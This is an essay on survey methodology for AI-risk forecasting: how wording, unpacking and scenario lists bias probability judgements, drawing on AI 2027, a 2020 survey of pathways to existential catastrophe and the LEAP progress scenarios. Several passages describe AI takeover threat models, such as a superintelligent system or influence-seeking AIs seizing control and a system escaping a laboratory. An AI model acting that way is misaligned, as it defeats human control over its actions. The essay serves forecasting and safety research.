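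For AI, the six answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, so the highest was 40 times the lowest. The team combined them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%.

The other risks on the list serve as a control. The five answers on war ranged from 20% to 40%, and the three people who answered on biological weapons said 2%, 2% and 2.5%. The threshold, deadline and team were the same for every risk, so they can't explain why the AI answers differed so much. The forecasters disagreed either about AI itself or about what belongs under the heading "AI".

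The rules allowed one event to count under several headings, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a world war would count three times. In the comments, one forecaster was still unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI row. Another included them and estimated a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That comes to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, the highest of the six answers. A forecaster with the same beliefs who excluded such wars would have given a lower number.

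So Samotsvety could have narrowed the range somewhat by saying which wars count, but that probably would not have closed a fortyfold gap. Redefinition alone would lower the 40% forecast to 1% only if the disputed kind of war accounted for nearly all of that forecaster's probability of a million deaths, and the forecaster's comment also mentions AI misuse and AI takeover. The rest of the gap must come from different beliefs about whether superintelligence will arrive within the decade and what it would do.

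A third forecaster, whose difficulty was unrelated to definitions, reported wavering between 0.2% and 20% and joked about taking a poll of one and averaging the results. The geometric mean of those two figures is 2%, which is one of the six answers. The figures differ by a factor of 100, more than the team's highest and lowest answers do.

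## How added detail changes a probability judgement

Making a scenario clearer usually makes it longer, and the extra words can do two different things to its probability. Some of them rule futures out. "An AI catastrophe that begins with the theft of a model" covers fewer futures than "an AI catastrophe", so it can't be more probable. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

whether or not the events are related, and whatever the forecaster believes about either.

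Some added detail only lists possibilities the event already included. "An AI catastrophe, whether through a pathogen, a war or anything else" covers the same futures as "an AI catastrophe", so its probability should be the same. In experiments, people often raise their estimates when given this kind of detail, and also when given detail that narrows the event.

### When the story seems likelier than its ending

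*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together, so the narrower outcome was judged more than three times as probable.

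A question about oil showed a smaller effect in the same direction. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic price rise. Students likewise gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

In these examples the added event looks like a cause of the original one, and that seems to matter a great deal. When Tversky and Kahneman told students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question used the age of an unrelated Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29%.

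Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. An invasion of Poland would quite probably have led to a diplomatic break, and this high conditional probability raises the estimate for the two events together. But people don't simply give the conditional probability as their answer. Students asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack answered 59% on average. Students who broke the rule on the original question, which asked what percentage of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, answered 45% on average.

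The same thing could easily happen in an AI survey. A respondent estimating the chance that an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory and then causes a catastrophe may partly report how likely a catastrophe would be if the system had already escaped. Her answer would then fall somewhere between that conditional probability and the probability that both events happen, and nobody could tell how close it was to either.

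Small changes to the question reduce this error. In one version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of students gave the narrower group the higher percentage. That fell to 31% when they first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. An AI survey can use the first change directly, by asking for the probability of the escape before asking for the probability of the escape and the catastrophe together. The second is harder to use because there is only one future, so respondents would have to imagine 100 of them.

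### Which answer is wrong?

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so none of them gave inconsistent answers. Perhaps the people who got the short question didn't think of Poland and would have given a higher number if they had. In that case, 0.14% is too low, and the longer question helped its readers by reminding them of a real danger. Or the invasion may have inflated the 0.47% by making a good story. As with the AI Impacts wordings about extinction, the two averages conflict but don't show which one to correct.

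Even when people see both versions of a description, they often judge the more detailed one more probable, though adding a detail can never raise the probability. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Internists made the same error in their own field. When they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, on average 91% of them placed an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

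Statistical training made people less likely to judge a detailed statement more probable than the same statement with less detail, at least when they could compare the two. On a version of the Linda problem that used a rating scale, 82% of undergraduates made this mistake, but only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did. When each person judged only one of the statements, training made little difference.

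Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of these so-called errors don't violate probability theory. On a frequentist view, probability is about how often things happen in a long series, so it doesn't apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. This view would also make forecasts of extinction meaningless. The objection doesn't cover every result, though. In another experiment, students bet on which of several short color sequences would turn up when a die was rolled 20 times. One sequence was identical to another except for an extra color at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. With real money at stake, 65% of students still bet on the longer one.

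A survey writer who wants coherent probabilities can show both versions to the same people, which gives them a chance to notice the conflict and fix it. If she wants to measure how the wording affects someone who sees only one version, she can assign respondents to the versions at random. Nearly everyone who answers a published AI risk survey sees only one version.

### Listing the ways it could happen

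Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory out of findings like these. In *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description H has some support, s(H), meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. When someone weighs H against its alternative, the judged probability is

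s(H) / [s(H) + s(alternative)].

The theory's main assumption is about unpacking, which means listing the particular ways an event could happen instead of naming it in general terms. If H1 and H2 are the only two ways that H can happen, and they don't overlap, then

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2).

A hypothesis gets at least as much support when its parts are named as when only the whole is named. Judging each part separately and adding up the results gives a total at least as high as judging the named parts together.

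Suppose that, for some forecaster, the words "AI catastrophe" have a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 19. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 1/20, or 5%. If the catastrophe is split into "deliberate use of AI by people" and "AI acting against people's wishes", with a combined support of 1.6, her estimate becomes 1.6/20.6, about 8%. If it is instead split into five narrower routes with a combined support of 2.5, her estimate becomes 2.5/21.5, about 12%, which is more than double the original although the event is the same.

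Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. A question that lists ways a catastrophe might be avoided (regulation, slow progress, successful safety research) should lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. So a survey writer can push the estimate in either direction without saying anything false.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, and each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

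| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these four outcomes has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Each group seems to have given too much weight to the outcome it was asked about and too little to the other three. When some medical students judged the chance that the same patient would survive his hospital stay and others judged the chance that he would die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The excess in the first case therefore isn't just a habit of overrating whatever the question is about.

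AI surveys often resemble the first of these experiments. Researchers ask experts about extinction in one study, permanent authoritarian rule in another and broadly shared prosperity in a third. If experts overestimate the probability of each outcome when they consider it alone, they could appear both more pessimistic and more optimistic than they are.

In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported that added detail can also lower an event's judged probability, when the event is unpacked into untypical examples followed by a catch-all for the rest. Someone who reads "an AI catastrophe caused by a faulty weather forecast, a rigged chess tournament or anything else" will probably think of weak examples first and never get to the strong ones. This contradicts the original form of support theory, in which a list never has less support than the general term. Whether a list raises or lowers the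 judged probability depends on whether its items are stronger or weaker than the ones the reader would have thought of unprompted. A writer who lists exotic routes to catastrophe to be thorough may therefore make catastrophe seem less likely.

### What happens to a missing cause

A list can also mislead by what it leaves out. Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined how the choice of branches affects people's estimates, using the example of a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details of the study.

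One group of college students saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and divided 100 failures among the seven. Another group saw the same diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had put 39% of failures in those three branches and 7.8% in "other", so the second group should have put about 47% in "other". They put 14% there and spread the difference across the three remaining named branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

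Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did the same task. Their figure for "other" rose from 6% with the full tree to 21.5% with the shorter one, when it should have reached 44%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople. This seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into "other", compared with about 16% for the students. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so neither conclusion is secure.

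Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for why people misjudge probabilities when a fault tree leaves out causes. The missing causes may not come to mind, the remaining categories may be vague enough to absorb them, or respondents may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The third explanation is worrying for AI surveys, because a list from a respected institute looks like a considered judgment about what matters. If the list omits gradual loss of human influence, respondents may conclude that experts don't take it seriously.

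In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. A short list of causes can therefore lower the estimate for the whole event as well as distort the share of probability assigned to each cause.

### The pull toward equal shares

The way a list divides the possibilities affects the probabilities people assign, even if the list leaves nothing out. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this *partition dependence* in 2005. People who divide probability among several categories tend to start from an equal share for each and then adjust too little, so their answers drift toward 50% with two categories and toward 20% with five. Fischhoff and colleagues had already found something similar in their car study, where people judged a branch more important when it was split into two.

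The doctors' answers partly fit this pattern. Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. Gastroenteritis averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, close to the equal shares of 33% and 17%. But "none of the above" got 50% on the short list, so the physicians weren't just dividing 100% equally among the options.

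To see what this could do to a disagreement, imagine that two forecasters accept for the sake of argument that an AI catastrophe has happened, and each has to say how probable it is that a pathogen was the means. A believes 60% and B believes 10%. Assume that each reports the average of her real belief and an equal share:

reported probability = ½ × belief + ½ × (1 / number of categories).

Respondents first get two categories, "a pathogen" and "anything else". They then get five: a pathogen, a war, an attack on infrastructure, a gradual loss of control, and anything else.

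| | A | B | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real belief | 60% | 10% | 50 | 6 |
| Answer with two categories | 55% | 30% | 25 | 1.8 |
| Answer with five categories | 40% | 15% | 25 | 2.7 |

Going from two categories to five lowers both answers by 15 points and doesn't change the gap between them in points. But with either list, that gap is only half the real one. The ratio shrinks too, so someone who checked both measures, as advised earlier, would still conclude that A and B had come closer together, even though neither has changed her mind. The weight of one half is only for illustration, and the pull on real experts may be much weaker.

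### Who moves, and by how much

The experiments so far mainly report average answers and error rates, which don't show whether detail narrows the spread of answers. We can infer what to expect from the mechanism behind each effect, but that doesn't replace measuring the spread.

If unpacking a catastrophe into specific scenarios doubles the support each forecaster assigns to it, it also doubles their odds. A forecaster at 20% goes to 33%, and a forecaster at 2% goes to just under 4%. The gap between them grows from 18 to 29 percentage points, but the gap in log-odds stays the same, so by that measure they disagree as much as before.

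Reminders ought to work differently, because they only affect people who had overlooked something. A safety researcher who has spent years studying the routes to catastrophe learns nothing from a list of five, but an economist who had only thought of killer robots may learn a lot. If the list triples the odds given by a forecaster at 2% and doesn't move one at 20%, their estimates become about 6% and 20%, a ratio of about 3.5 instead of 10. This narrowing would be good, since it comes from sharing information. The mechanics did better on the shortened fault tree, which hints that people who know more depend less on the list. A list could also lower the worried forecaster's estimate, if it included ways of preventing a catastrophe that she had overlooked.

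The tendency to assign equal shares of probability also narrows the spread of estimates, but for a bad reason. In the data, this narrowing could look just like the effect of a successful reminder.

Two checks can help distinguish respondents who learned of a danger they had missed from those who only reacted to the categories. One is to regroup the same routes, by merging two categories or splitting one, and give the new list to a random half of the respondents. Regrouping doesn't tell anyone about a new danger, so if the two halves answer differently, the layout is affecting their answers. The other is to repeat the original short question at the end. Respondents who learned of a danger should now give a higher answer to it than before, while the others have less reason to. This check is weaker because people like to be consistent with what they said a few minutes earlier.

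Detail that narrows the event can widen the ratio by exposing a disagreement about the route, as in the earlier example of the AI-designed pathogen.

### AI 2027

The experiments added a few words of detail, but a scenario can be as long as a short book. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own AI research while racing a Chinese competitor. In one ending, the race continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

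The story in *AI 2027* is almost certainly false as a single prediction. If it made only 20 claims, each with a 90% chance of being true given all the earlier ones, the chance of all 20 being true would be about 12%, and it makes far more than 20. *AI 2027* doesn't dispute this. It offers the story as one concrete path among many and invites people who disagree to write their own.

The authors argue that writing out each month turns vague expectations into a sequence in which every step has to follow from the last, which exposes gaps that are hidden in a vague claim like "AI progress will be fast". It also lets a critic point to the month where she stops believing the story, which is more useful than a disagreement over whether the probability is 20% or 2%. Tversky and Kahneman would accept much of this. They say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible,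 but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

Critics of *AI 2027* worry that its vivid story gives the forecast more authority than the modeling justifies. The experiments give them some support, since adding a chain of causes and effects raises people's probability estimates when it should lower them. A reader who finishes the story more worried could check whether any step was new to her and still seems plausible on its own. If one does, she has probably learned something, but otherwise the storytelling itself may have raised her worry.

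A story is also a poor way to represent an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Tversky and Kahneman point out that when a plan would succeed through a series of likely steps, its success seems more probable than an equally probable failure, because no single story describes the failure. A skeptic can argue that an AI's plan to take over could fail in countless ways that no narrative can cover, and a worried researcher can argue the same about humanity's plan to keep AI under control.

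The strongest defence of AI 2027 against the charge of storytelling is that its predictions have dates, so they can be checked. The dates in its chapters on 2025 and most of 2026 have already passed. In early 2026 its authors graded the predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had been slower than in the scenario. This is evidence against the scenario's dates, but weaker evidence against its sequence, since the events could still happen in the same order a year or two late. The authors may have graded their own predictions generously, particularly those without numbers, but few forecasts of AI catastrophe have made predictions that can be graded at all.

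Even if the early chapters all came true, much of the disagreement would remain. Suppose a worried forecaster had given those chapters a 60% chance and a skeptic 40%. Their coming true would favor the worried forecaster by a factor of only 1.5, which is small compared with a hundredfold disagreement about extinction. If both had given them 60%, it wouldn't favor either. The concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 disagreed mainly about what would follow very capable AI. For people like them, the informative chapters are the last ones, which can't be checked until it is too late to be useful.

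## Writing a set of scenarios that covers the possibilities

A survey writer who wants to know which kind of catastrophe people expect, or how far they think AI will get by 2030, needs several scenarios. Respondents divide 100% among them, which works only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility. If the future a respondent expects isn't on the list, they have to assign its probability to the wrong scenario or leave it out.

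When scenarios overlap, people who agree can appear to disagree. The Samotsvety forecasters' uncertainty about where to count wars caused by AI suggested this problem. If a list offers both "war" and "misuse of AI", two people who each see a 30% chance of a war with AI-designed weapons can put it under different headings and seem to differ by 30 points on both.

A set also needs neutral labels, because a name like "slow progress" influences how respondents judge a description before they have read it. The set must also be short, because LEAP's median expert spent only about seven to nine minutes on each question, including writing their reasons.

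### Why a set can't have everything

The possibilities multiply quickly, as the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) illustrates. For the first edition, developed in 2023, the office chose five important and uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which makes 2^5 = 32 combinations. After it removed the incoherent ones, 13 were left, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six factors on five-point scales, which makes 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, and the office again wrote up five.

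The first set therefore omits eight futures that passed the coherence check, so it wouldn't make sense to divide 100% probability among the five that remain. The office intends its scenarios for testing policies, warns that the real future will mix elements of several, and gives no likelihoods. Names like "Augmented Growth" and "Take-Off" are also harmless in a policy workshop. But a survey writer can't use such a set to ask how probable each scenario is.

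Adding "something else" completes any list of scenarios, but it is not much of a solution. The students and mechanics who divided up car failures assigned too few of them to that category, and when respondents do use it, the writer learns only that they were thinking of something not on the list.

Precise scenarios make it harder to cover all the possibilities, because each added detail narrows a scenario and leaves more futures that fit none of them. For example, if one scenario has a single AI system taking over within days and another has many systems taking over across decades, neither includes a single system that takes decades. The writer can close that gap with vaguer descriptions, but then respondents will picture different things. She could instead add clauses to say where borderline cases belong, but fewer respondents would read to the end.

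### How safety researchers divided up the danger in 2020

A survey from August 2020 ran into most of these problems. Its results are dated, since respondents answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, but few other surveys have asked specialists to divide the risk among named pathways. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) report that they invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then estimate the probability that each pathway had led to it.

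| Pathway | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. |
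| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence. Cases of superintelligence or influence-seeking AIs don't count. |
| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI and causes a catastrophe. Misuse in a war that happened only because of AI doesn't count. |
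| Other | Anything else. |

The pathway about easy-to-measure goals is the least familiar. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the survey, gives the example of a robot police officer that is ordered to reduce the crime rate and responds by making it as hard as possible for people to report crimes.

Under the survey's definition, an existential catastrophe was due to AI if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The survey's writers later said they had meant to include such cases and should have told respondents so.

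The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named pathways and 20% for "other". The means were 15% to 18% for the named pathways and 25% for "other". Hardly any individual expert thought the five named pathways were about equally likely, even though the averages were similar. For every pathway, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the six options.

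For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the answers were on average 13 percentage points from their mean. Clarke and colleagues calculate that this distance would be about 28 points if respondents formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option. On this measure, the real respondents were nearly halfway to total polarization. But they had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die.

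The pathways' means may also be nearly equal partly because some respondents tended to split their answers evenly across the six options, giving each about 17%. The outliers show that many respondents did not do this.

Assuming that a catastrophe happens also hides a large disagreement about how likely it is. According to Astral Codex Ten, the same respondents' estimates of that likelihood ranged from 0.1% to 100%. If the respondents at the two extremes both gave superintelligence a 20% share, they would appear to agree, but one would put the overall probability of that scenario at 0.02% and the other at 20%.

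### What the labels and the leftovers reveal

Clarke and colleagues named the first pathway after *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and later thought this was probably a mistake. The book describes many scenarios, but they meant only the one most readers remember. A respondent could easily have included the others, or given an opinion of the book instead. The researchers named the next two pathways "Part 2" and "Part 1" of "What failure looks like", after an essay by Christiano. Those names are neutral enough, but someone who hasn't read the essay can't tell from them what the pathways are.

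The name matters for one of the survey's results. 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for superintelligence since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may simply have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first, rather than lost faith in the classic story of a sudden takeover.

The boundary between war and misuse is also unclear. In a border war that would have broken out without AI, one side might destroy civilization with a weapon that only AI could have designed. This fits the description of war, but it also seems to fit misuse, because the misuse description excludes only wars that happened because of AI. The wording "deliberate misuse outside a war" would have been shorter and left no overlap.

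On average, respondents gave about a quarter of the probability to "other". Most of the scenarios they wrote in had no public write-up at the time, so the named pathways did miss possibilities that specialists took seriously. But at least a few respondents described their "other" scenario as a variation on one of the three pathways in which AI takes control. For example, the superintelligence description requires a single system, hostile goals and a quick rise. A respondent who expected all of that except the quick rise could reasonably have chosen "other", or chosen superintelligence as close enough. The 25% therefore includes both new dangers and familiar ones that didn't quite fit the descriptions, and nobody can tell how much of each without reading the comments.

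Scenario writers can solve the second problem by deciding which details define a pathway and marking the rest as examples. A scenario worded as "AI systems take control of the future against people's wishes, whether one system or many, and whether in days or decades" would have covered the variations. But it would have merged pathways that Clarke and colleagues wanted to compare, so they would have needed follow-up questions about the number of systems and the speed of the takeover.

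### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Lists of pathways usually have one cause per entry, which suits some catastrophes better than others. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates *decisive* risks, where an abrupt large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects, from *accumulative* ones, where many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She argues that most writing on existential risk from AI has focused on the decisive kind.

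A decisive catastrophe begins with one superintelligent system, which can reach nearly every part of society and grows stronger with each step. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many AI systems that each disrupt some part of society, such as the job market or the news. These disruptions interact, and each makes it harder to recover from the next.

Kasirzadeh's main example takes place in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to attack, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal, but then a cyberattack that relies on AI takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can't coordinate because nobody trusts anybody, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

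The accumulative catastrophe could fall under three entries on the 2020 list. It isn't superintelligence, because no single system takes over, and the AIs don't seek influence. A respondent could choose misuse because of the cyberattack, war if the wars are what finally destroys civilization, or "other" if neither captures what went wrong. The total for slow disasters with several interacting causes therefore can't be recovered from the answers.

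The list does include one slow pathway, the one about easy-to-measure goals. In it, people could lose influence gradually, with no abrupt event and no final collapse, so it is neither decisive nor accumulative by Kasirzadeh's definitions. A writer who replaced the six options with her two categories would still need an "other" option.

Her two types are also hard to tell apart. Every accumulative catastrophe ends with a trigger, and a large enough trigger would have been decisive by itself. To classify the blackout of 2040, the clairvoyant would have to know whether civilization would have survived the same attack had it been stronger. She had the same problem with "would not have happened without AI". A writer could instead sort catastrophes by something observable, such as whether most of the deaths or the loss of control came within one year.

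Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, which it must be to count in a survey about existential catastrophe. Someone could find the whole story of 2040 plausible and still give it almost no share of the existential risk because they expect the survivors to rebuild.

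Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the real world is this complicated, and that the difficulty is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. The complexity also makes the 2040 story far less probable than accumulative catastrophe in general, because many specific events would all have to happen. A survey collecting probabilities should therefore ask about the general description and offer the story, if at all, as an example.

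### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

Scenarios can also describe how far AI gets by a given date. In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030. Respondents forecast what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each one as "best matching" the general level of AI progress.

The scenarios are about what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. AI counts as able to do a task only if some system can do it cheaply and reliably. "Cheaply" means that the computing costs no more than a suitable professional in 2025 would be paid for spending the same time on the task. What counts as "reliably" depends on the context, but it typically means at least as reliably as people who did the task professionally in 2025.

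In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student but rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, settle most customer complaints, and plan and book a week's family vacation. Its short stories are respectable, but its novels need heavy rewriting. It can produce a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major label. No car drives itself in all conditions. Robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, but more slowly than most people and with occasional help.

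Murphy and colleagues summarize the moderate scenario as one in which AI is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans in most domains. The Forecasting Research Institute's examples of rapid progress include novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, years of research done in days or weeks, and new cancer cures that AI develops independently.

On average, experts expected 28% of the panel to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. (These are forecasts of vote shares, which the first version of the report wrongly presented as probabilities.)

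Four days after publication, Bouchard (2025) objected to the choice of scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. In Bouchard's reading, even the scenario with the least progress described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across the board. Respondents who expected AI to stall therefore had no scenario to choose. Worse, starting the list so high may raise people's expectations through anchoring, by suggesting that a good deal of progress is the least a sensible person could expect. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI more or less stagnates.

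Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the LEAP report, replied that "best matching" covers worlds where progress is slower than in the slow scenario, because slow is still the nearest of the three. That is correct, so the set formally covers everything. But as Bouchard pointed out, this doesn't answer the worry about anchoring. It also makes the answer less informative, since someone who votes for slow could expect the dishwasher robots or nothing new at all. Murphy and colleagues blurred this distinction when their summary described the slow scenario as progress that levels off close to where it already was.

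Murphy also replied that some people had told the institute the opposite of what Bouchard said, that the slow scenario had already been achieved. Murphy added that a more complete set of scenarios would have demanded more of respondents' attention. The institute had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but longer surveys also make answers worse, so it kept this question brief and left completeness to other questions. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that respondents' answers did not suggest that they found the slow scenario wildly demanding. He agreed that an option for progress that fell short of all three scenarios might have helped.

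Bouchard answered that answers to only one version of a question can't reveal an anchoring effect, and this seems right. The institute could give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI is no better in 2030 than in 2025. If the combined share for "slow" and "no better" far exceeded the other half's share for "slow", the wording would be influencing people's answers. But people give some probability to a fourth category merely because it is listed, so a further group should get an extra scenario at the fast end to measure that effect.

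In the same year, some readers thought the same text described nearly human-level AI and others thought it described something that already existed. Two such people could have identical expectations for 2030 and give very different answers. Bouchard lists several ways this can happen. Readers may disagree about whether the listed tasks are all that AI can do or samples of a thousand more, and about whether any novel counts or only one that people would buy. Tereick thought the scenario meant that AI could do some of the tasks in each job without replacing the workers.

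### The slow scenario in late 2026

Progress since then makes the slow scenario look less ambitious, at least for software. The Government Office for Science cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that by February 2026 the best systems had about a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Presumably they did at least as well on eight-hour tasks, and in the slow scenario AI completes half of the eight-hour jobs. On this reading, AI reached the software part of that scenario nearly five years early.

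A 50% success rate may or may not meet the scenario's reliability condition. AI could dependably do half of the jobs and always fail at the rest, which would meet it, or have an even chance on every job, which no client would call reliable. If we require 80% success instead, the best measured job length was only 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert in that survey gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours at that standard by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. So, depending on the success rate we require, either AI met this part of the scenario in early 2026 or the median expert expected it to do so only around the scenario's deadline.

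Those dates may be too late. On a benchmark of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent results suggest that these forecasts substantially underestimate progress. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work, which is a reason to expect later dates.

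Bouchard notes, however, that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The Metaculus question has many requirements that the slow scenario doesn't, as Bouchard acknowledges in a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A world in 2030 with superb programming systems and clumsy robots would exceed the slow scenario in programming and perhaps fall short of it in robotics. Under LEAP's instructions, respondents facing such a mix choose the best match "in sum", so each of them must decide how much weight to give each ability.

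Bouchard's "nearly AGI" therefore looks too strong now, at least for the software part. The question may still have been a poor one in 2025, when a respondent could reasonably have expected AI to stall and should have been able to say so. In spring 2026, LEAP avoided this problem in a related question by asking when the rapid scenario will arrive. Respondents can give any date, so the question's writer doesn't have to describe the slower scenarios.

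### Rewriting the slow scenario

A writer who wants to keep three scenarios could replace the slow one with this:

> **Level A.** On December 31, 2030, the best AI system's score on the test jobs is no more than 10 percentage points above the best score on January 1, 2027. The test jobs are 200 freelance software jobs, chosen at random from those that took an experienced engineer about a month in 2025. The score is the percentage of jobs that a system completes on its first attempt, for no more than the engineer's pay, to the satisfaction of reviewers who don't know who did the work.

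Levels B and C would then both be rises of more than 10 points. The final score would still be below that of experienced engineers on the same jobs in level B, and would equal or beat theirs in level C.

The new name doesn't imply that this amount of progress is disappointing. Respondents can still infer the order from the letters, so the writer might show half of them the list from C to A.

The comparison with a dated score addresses Bouchard's main complaint, which was that stagnation had no place. It also removes the argument over whether the scenario has already happened, because AI at the start of 2027 is at level A by definition. The levels now meet at fixed numbers, so every possible score belongs to exactly one level, and nobody needs to judge which fits best.

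The original left the meaning of "reliably" to context. This version counts the jobs a system completes on its first attempt, which makes the score easy to interpret. A system with an even chance of completing each job would score about 50%. The cost limit stays because a system could otherwise score well by spending a fortune on each job. The jobs are longer because systems already do well on eight-hour jobs, which would leave too little room above level A. The writer should run the test before sending out the survey, in case systems already do well on month-long jobs too.

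Removing the songs, novels, vacations and dishwashers has the biggest drawback of the changes. Level A now describes only software, so someone who wants to know about AI in general has to ask about the other fields too. With five fields at three levels each, a single set would need 3^5 = 243 scenarios to cover every combination. Five separate questions would need only 15 short descriptions, which a respondent can read in a few minutes. But her answers wouldn't show which advances she expects to happen together, and a forecast of catastrophe may depend on that.

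## Stating the circumstances the forecaster should assume

A survey writer can also use a level of AI progress as a condition. Respondents are told to assume that AI has reached that level by 2030 and asked what happens next, instead of being asked to predict the level. This matters because a scenario description with a precise outcome and date usually still leaves open how capable the AI is, which safeguards exist and how governments respond, and respondents make different assumptions about these.

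### Counting the obstacles or assuming them away

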